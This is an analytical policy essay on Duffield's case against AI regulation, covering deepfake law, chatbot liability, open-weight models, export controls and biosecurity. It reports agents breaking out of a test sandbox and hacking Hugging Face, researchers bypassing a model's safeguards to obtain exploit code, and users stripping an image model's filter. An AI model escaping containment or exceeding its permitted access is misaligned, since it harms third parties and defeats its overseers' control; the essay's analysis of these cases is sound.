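Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. The Babylon Bee, a satirical site, challenged the law together with Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident who wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's Democratic governor. Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked the law on January 30, 2026, three days before its election-year restrictions were due to resume.

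Park also found that the state had a compelling interest but that the law was too broad. The state's lawyer conceded that it reached a private message seen by one person. It also covered anything made with "digital technology", which it did not define. The state's own expert agreed that voter education helps people spot deepfakes and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. In response, Park cited a Supreme Court precedent that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also found that Hawaii had not shown why its existing laws, including defamation law, were insufficient.

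Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, calls the ruling astute, but part of Park's reasoning looks vulnerable. She decided the case without a trial, at a stage when judges are not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence. The experts disagreed about whether corrections work against deepfakes, and she concluded "despite the competing evidence" that they appeared to be a viable alternative. Her better answer to this objection is that Hawaii had the burden of proof.

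Both rulings support Duffield's view that a new technology doesn't change the basic rules. Neither judge had to decide whether a machine's output is speech, because people had made the parodies and wanted to publish them. Hawaii's law was unconstitutional even though it assigned blame roughly as Duffield wants, by exempting developers of the technology used to make a deepfake and targeting those who distributed it.

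### The user, not the toolmaker

Duffield told Human Progress that responsibility for misuse should rest with the user, because "they're the one employing the tool after all". A company may sell a printer without ensuring that nobody can print government secrets on it. VHS recorders were legal even though people could use them to copy tapes illegally. He objects to placing controls "at essentially the printing press level".

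Supreme Court copyright rulings support him up to a point. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Court refused to hold the maker of the Betamax video recorder liable for customers' copying, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. But in 2005 it held that a company that promotes its product as a way to infringe copyright can be liable for users' infringement, so a toolmaker's immunity depends partly on its own conduct.

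Duffield says the authorities should prosecute people who misuse AI, for example someone who retrains an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, to produce child sexual abuse imagery. That works only if the law forbids what the user did. Sunstein points out that in 2002 the Supreme Court protected virtual child pornography, a decision he thinks was "highly vulnerable" even then. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law, but they have to prove more.

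Sunstein also thinks the Constitution might allow the government to require developers to stop their systems from spreading libel, extortion or child pornography. He adds that a law against all "unprotected speech" by AI could be too vague to enforce. If he is right, the Constitution doesn't require Duffield's rule, and Duffield has to defend it as good policy.

A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University tests Duffield's rule in a case where the user plainly meant harm. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She answered that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI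 In Shooting Suit*. Under Duffield's rule, only the gunman is responsible. But unlike a printer-maker, which never learns what its customers print, a company that hosts a chatbot can monitor conversations. Duffield would probably respond, as he has about social media, that there are too many messages to police without constant mistakes.

### When the model writes the words

On social media, Section 230 already achieves much of what Duffield's rule would. It may not do the same for chatbots, because a service that helps to develop content is itself an information content provider. Unlike the movable type in Duffield's comparison, a chatbot arranges the letters itself.

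Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, argued in 2023 that courts would probably treat ChatGPT as a content provider for this reason. He regretted this because he expected companies facing constant lawsuits to offer much less. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks the law does not protect a service that helps create the content. Jess Miers disagreed, arguing that a chatbot responds to its user's prompt and draws on other people's writing, much as a search engine does when it completes a query or shows an excerpt from a page.

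Miers's argument is strongest when the user supplies the wrongful content. Sunstein imagines a man who asks ChatGPT for a libelous statement about his neighbor and posts the result. The man chose to commit the libel, and a court could judge him as it would anyone else who spreads a false story, by asking what he knew. The argument is much weaker when the user asks an innocent question and the model fabricates a claim that someone committed a crime.

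ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI defended itself with something close to Duffield's rule. The company called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" and cited terms of use that make users responsible for its output. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer.

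Under Duffield's rule, Walters would have no one to sue, because the journalist neither misused the tool nor published the falsehood. If the journalist had believed it and told Walters's employer, Walters could have lost his job over a sentence the tool generated.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his suit against Google over false statements by its AI. Google was ordered to defend the suit in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck is trying to prove actual malice, the knowing or reckless falsehood that *Sullivan* requires, which is difficult when no employee wrote the statements. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls his theory "sensational" because it involves a chatbot allegedly producing incriminating information about its maker.

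Senators Hawley and Blumenthal tried to settle the Section 230 question with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in June 2023. It would have removed the hosting protection from any claim where the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by the service. Critics objected that "involves" covers far more than chatbots. If someone used Facebook's AI tool to fix the grammar of a libelous post, Facebook might lose its protection even though the user had written the libel.

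Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. If Perault and Cox are right, it would have changed little for what a chatbot makes up, which Section 230 does not cover anyway. It would mainly have affected ordinary services with AI features, including small ones that cannot afford the lawsuits. Duffield's argument about start-ups applies directly to these small services.

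### Harm that no user intended

Duffield's examples of misuse all involve a person who wants to do something wrong, but Techdirt recounts a different kind of case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in what it thought was a sealed environment. The agents broke out through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Techdirt says they had not really gone rogue, because their task was to reach a goal by any means necessary.

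Techdirt reports a general view that criminal hacking charges are unlikely. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, and no human decided to break in.

A federal appeals court interpreted the same statute in August 2026, in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose AI browser assistant shops on behalf of its users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the statute and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. This closely matches Duffield's own rule. But the ruling came early in the case and on particular facts, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that the court left open whether a developer could have enough control over an agent to count as the one accessing a computer.

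In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI both built the agents and set them to work, so it was toolmaker and user, with no customer in between. Duffield's rule therefore makes OpenAI responsible. The First Amendment is unlikely to shield the company, since breaking into a computer is not expression even when an agent does it by writing code. But Duffield's rule lacks a standard of care. A user who misuses a tool on purpose is easy to blame, but Duffield doesn't say how careful a user must be to avoid blame when a tool does damage that nobody asked for.

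An ordinary customer's agent could also break into a computer while running an innocent errand. Duffield's rule would make the customer responsible, because the customer employed the tool. But the developer, unlike the customer, could have inspected the model or tested it beforehand. Sunstein compares cases like this to product liability, where courts ask what the manufacturer did and what it should have known.

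## Why does Duffield oppose limits on who can build and use AI models?

Duffield's argument for open access is partly a response to Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. In September 2022, she wanted the government to control which AI models the public could download. Such control would take effect earlier than product liability, which applies after a tool has hurt someone.

### The Eshoo letter

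On August 22, 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images. OpenAI ran its rival DALL-E 2 on its own servers and could refuse requests, but anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it at home. A month later, Eshoo complained about this "unsafe release" to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office, in a letter that Vote Smart reproduces. Users had already made pictures of badly beaten Asian women and pornography of real people, and she thought some had probably made sexual images of minors. Stable Diffusion had a filter, but users could bypass it by changing the code.

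Eshoo compared AI models to nuclear materials, which can produce energy or atrocities. She asked the executive branch to use whatever powers it had, including export controls, which restrict access to a technology by foreign countries or nationals. In October she sent a second letter, about AI and biosecurity, according to DataGuidance.

Duffield told Human Progress that Eshoo had deemed open-source models unsafe, and that by this standard "there's no real way to democratize AI". This is a little unfair to Eshoo, who objected to a release without working safeguards and called herself an advocate of democratizing access, partly through a national research cloud. But Duffield is right that her objection would rule out almost any capable open image model, because people who can edit a model's code can remove its safeguards. A research cloud would give scientists computing power without giving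 hobbyists a model to modify.

### His reasons for wide access

In December 2022, Duffield thought it was too early for much regulation because nobody yet knew how people would use or misuse generative AI. Lawmakers could predict some misuses but would miss others. He also wanted society to make its mistakes early, since many lessons from the first tools would apply to stronger ones.

That was a sensible argument for waiting, but it gets weaker every year. If the early years were for learning, legislators should be able to use those lessons by now. The argument also assumes that early mistakes are small enough to recover from, and that later models will fail in similar ways.

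His third reason is that existing gaps in wealth and power would widen if only "vetted or powerful" people could use AI. He expects the technology to help people who depend on experts and institutions. A client could revise an architect's drawings without drafting skill, a novice could write working software, and an AI assistant could deal with the county website or the airline.

Duffield also fears that restrictions would lead to AI being developed for military purposes. He expects a government determined to prevent misuse to restrict who may have a model, because that is easier than policing what the model produces. Development would then move into government and academia, and the military would supply much of the money and choose the goals. He gives nuclear energy as an example.

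The American nuclear program was military before there was any civilian industry to restrict, so the example doesn't show that restrictions made it military. Open release doesn't keep AI models away from armies either, since they can download them like anyone else.

Duffield accepts a company's private choice to close its model, but his worry about inequality applies to that choice too. If every leading company kept its best model for rich customers, inequality would grow even without a law limiting access. Brooks (2025), who used to run public policy at Stability AI, accepts this implication in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source*, warning that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create "a new form of digital feudalism".

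### What he concedes

Duffield takes the alignment problem seriously. This is the difficulty of making an AI system's goals match people's goals. He retells a well-known thought experiment in which someone orders a powerful AI to make paperclips, and it buys factories, strips the earth for materials and destroys humanity without malice. He accepts that such systems would need limits on how they carry out orders, and that they might deceive people.

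He then asks, "aligned with who?" He doubts that humanity shares a single interest beyond not being turned into paperclips. An assistant that serves one person faithfully may harm another, so he treats much of the alignment problem as a problem of human misuse. The question is a good one, but it doesn't address the danger of a system that nobody can control, such as the paperclip machine. Sharing such a system widely only increases the number of people who might give it a careless order.

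Duffield also concedes that AI could help people commit violence. He says we are lucky that most people who become terrorists "just aren't very bright". The FBI sometimes gives a bumbling suspect a fake bomb and then arrests him. Duffield says an AI assistant could help the same man build a real one, and "it's not going to arrest them afterwards".

Duffield still prefers wide access because he thinks many misuses would be worse if only governments and the powerful had AI. This argument assumes that limits would leave AI with dangerous people instead of keeping it from them, and that ordinary people can use their own access to protect themselves. The second assumption is reasonable for propaganda, which people can use AI to expose and answer, but much less reasonable for bombs, because having the same assistant does little to protect a bomber's neighbors.

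The comparison also leaves out a middle option, in which everyone can use a model but only the company holds the weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Most of the benefits Duffield described came from such services. ChatGPT wrote the lawn-mower's emails, and GitHub's Copilot helped the novice programmer. A ban on publishing weights would have left both services running. His best answer is that whoever hosts a model can also weaken it or switch it off, perhaps because an official demands it.

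### Licenses, safety tests and disclosure

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a license if a company broke safety standards. Altman said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

No response from Duffield to a licensing plan has surfaced, but he would probably object that a license would require permission before publication, and that big companies could afford the application more easily than their challengers. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) answered a similar plan by calling for "openness, humility and broad consultation".

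California's SB 1047 came closer to becoming law. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes the version that passed the state senate in 2024. The developer of a very large model would have had to either certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, or take precautions against such uses. A company probably cannot keep up those precautions once it has published a model's weights, so the bill would have blocked open releases of models that the developer could not certify as safe.

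Opponents of the bill relied on the *Bernstein* cases of the 1990s, in which a mathematician challenged export controls on encryption software and judges treated source code as speech. These cases are probably the best precedent for Duffield, who also objects to export controls on an expressive technology. The *Lawfare* piece replies that people write and read source code, while a machine-learning process produces weights that nobody can read. It argues that a state isn't censoring a message when it restricts weights because of what they can do. The piece compares the bill to a burn ban in a dry year, which is lawful even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

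This is a strong answer about the weights themselves, but readers and users also have an interest in what a model lets them do. The courts have not settled the question, so Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Supreme Court has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

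The final version of SB 1047 dropped the certificate. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Eshoo was one of eight California Democrats in Congress who said they would support a veto, partly because they expected the bill to discourage open releases. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger.

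A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is much milder. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They don't need permission to release a model, and they may still publish its weights.

Duffield's argument about access therefore hardly applies to SB 53. A duty to test doesn't restrict access either, unless a bad result blocks the release. A disclosure rule does raise a speech question, because it forces a company to say something. LawAI explains that courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates what a speaker must say, but use a test that is easier for the law to pass when the speech is commercial. California's AB 2013, which makes developers describe their training data, has already led to a court case on this point. A requirement to report facts about a product is easier to defend than a requirement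 to publish opinions about its social effects. Duffield's concern about start-ups would matter if such duties reached small companies, but SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The June 2026 order

The federal government eventually used the tool Eshoo had suggested, but on closed models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

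Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In a letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department whether open-weight models with the same capability were still in public use (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

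The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries but applied it to foreigners from every country. Export law covers the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. Commerce could argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but the department's rules for foreigners inside the United States exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

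In 2022, Duffield warned against reserving AI for vetted users and weakening the version available to everyone else. Access returned much as he had feared after Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. The government first let approved American organizations use Mythos 5. The public got Fable back on July 1 with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in effect gave the US government's answer to "aligned with who?" when he described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

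*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. By August the administration had reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls voluntary "in name only". The framework was still secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the models covered among the unknowns. Duffield had thought strict regulation unlikely because politicians lacked the will, and he was right for several years but not about 2026.

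The episode is strong evidence against secret, improvised controls but weaker evidence against limits in general. Even Anthropic, the company affected, said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it supported a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in statute.

The public could still use other AI models after the order. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it advertised as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat the release as a response to the order, but training a model takes much longer than a day. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage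 among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, so the order can't explain it, but the growth does mean that customers who lost Fable had alternatives.

### Open models and biological weapons

The leading open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, depending on the measure, according to Lawfare.

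This helps Duffield's case because people without special permission can have nearly the best technology. But it also means that a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon be available without the company's safeguards. And open models don't necessarily spread power as widely as he hopes. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, disputes the claim that they break up oligopolies. SecureWorld reports in *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among more than 25 companies that urged Washington in July not to restrict open-weight models. Some of the industry's largest firms evidently expect to benefit from them.

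Biology is the hardest test of Duffield's preference for wide access. According to Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel's *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025), four leading companies disclosed that year that their models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model passed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule that out.

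An AI model that shows expertise on a test may still not enable an amateur to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not remove the need for practical skill. It is weaker evidence about people who already have some training, or about the much stronger models of late 2026, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect.

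The case for limits rests on what happens if the next result is different. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They cannot recall it if it turns out to help people make a pathogen, and users can remove its refusals. Duffield wants to prosecute those who misuse AI, but prosecution would come after the outbreak, and the threat of prison won't deter someone who is willing to die. He also hopes that society will learn from early mistakes, but that approach fails if one mistake can kill thousands of people.

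Duffield's side can reply that American limits would not remove the danger. The best downloadable model is Chinese, so a US ban on publishing weights would mainly remove American alternatives. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that open models spread defensive tools, and that companies providing access to a model are often best placed to stop abuse. No such company is involved when someone runs a model on a private computer, but governments can also guard against misuse without limiting who can use AI, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

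This reply works well against a ban on open models but less well against a duty to test the most powerful ones before publishing their weights. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued for roughly such a duty, opposing bans but asking developers of open models to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. That rule would still block a release if the developer could not make the model safe enough. Duffield would probably see this as a control on the printing press, but he would have to explain why the public is safer with that model than without it.
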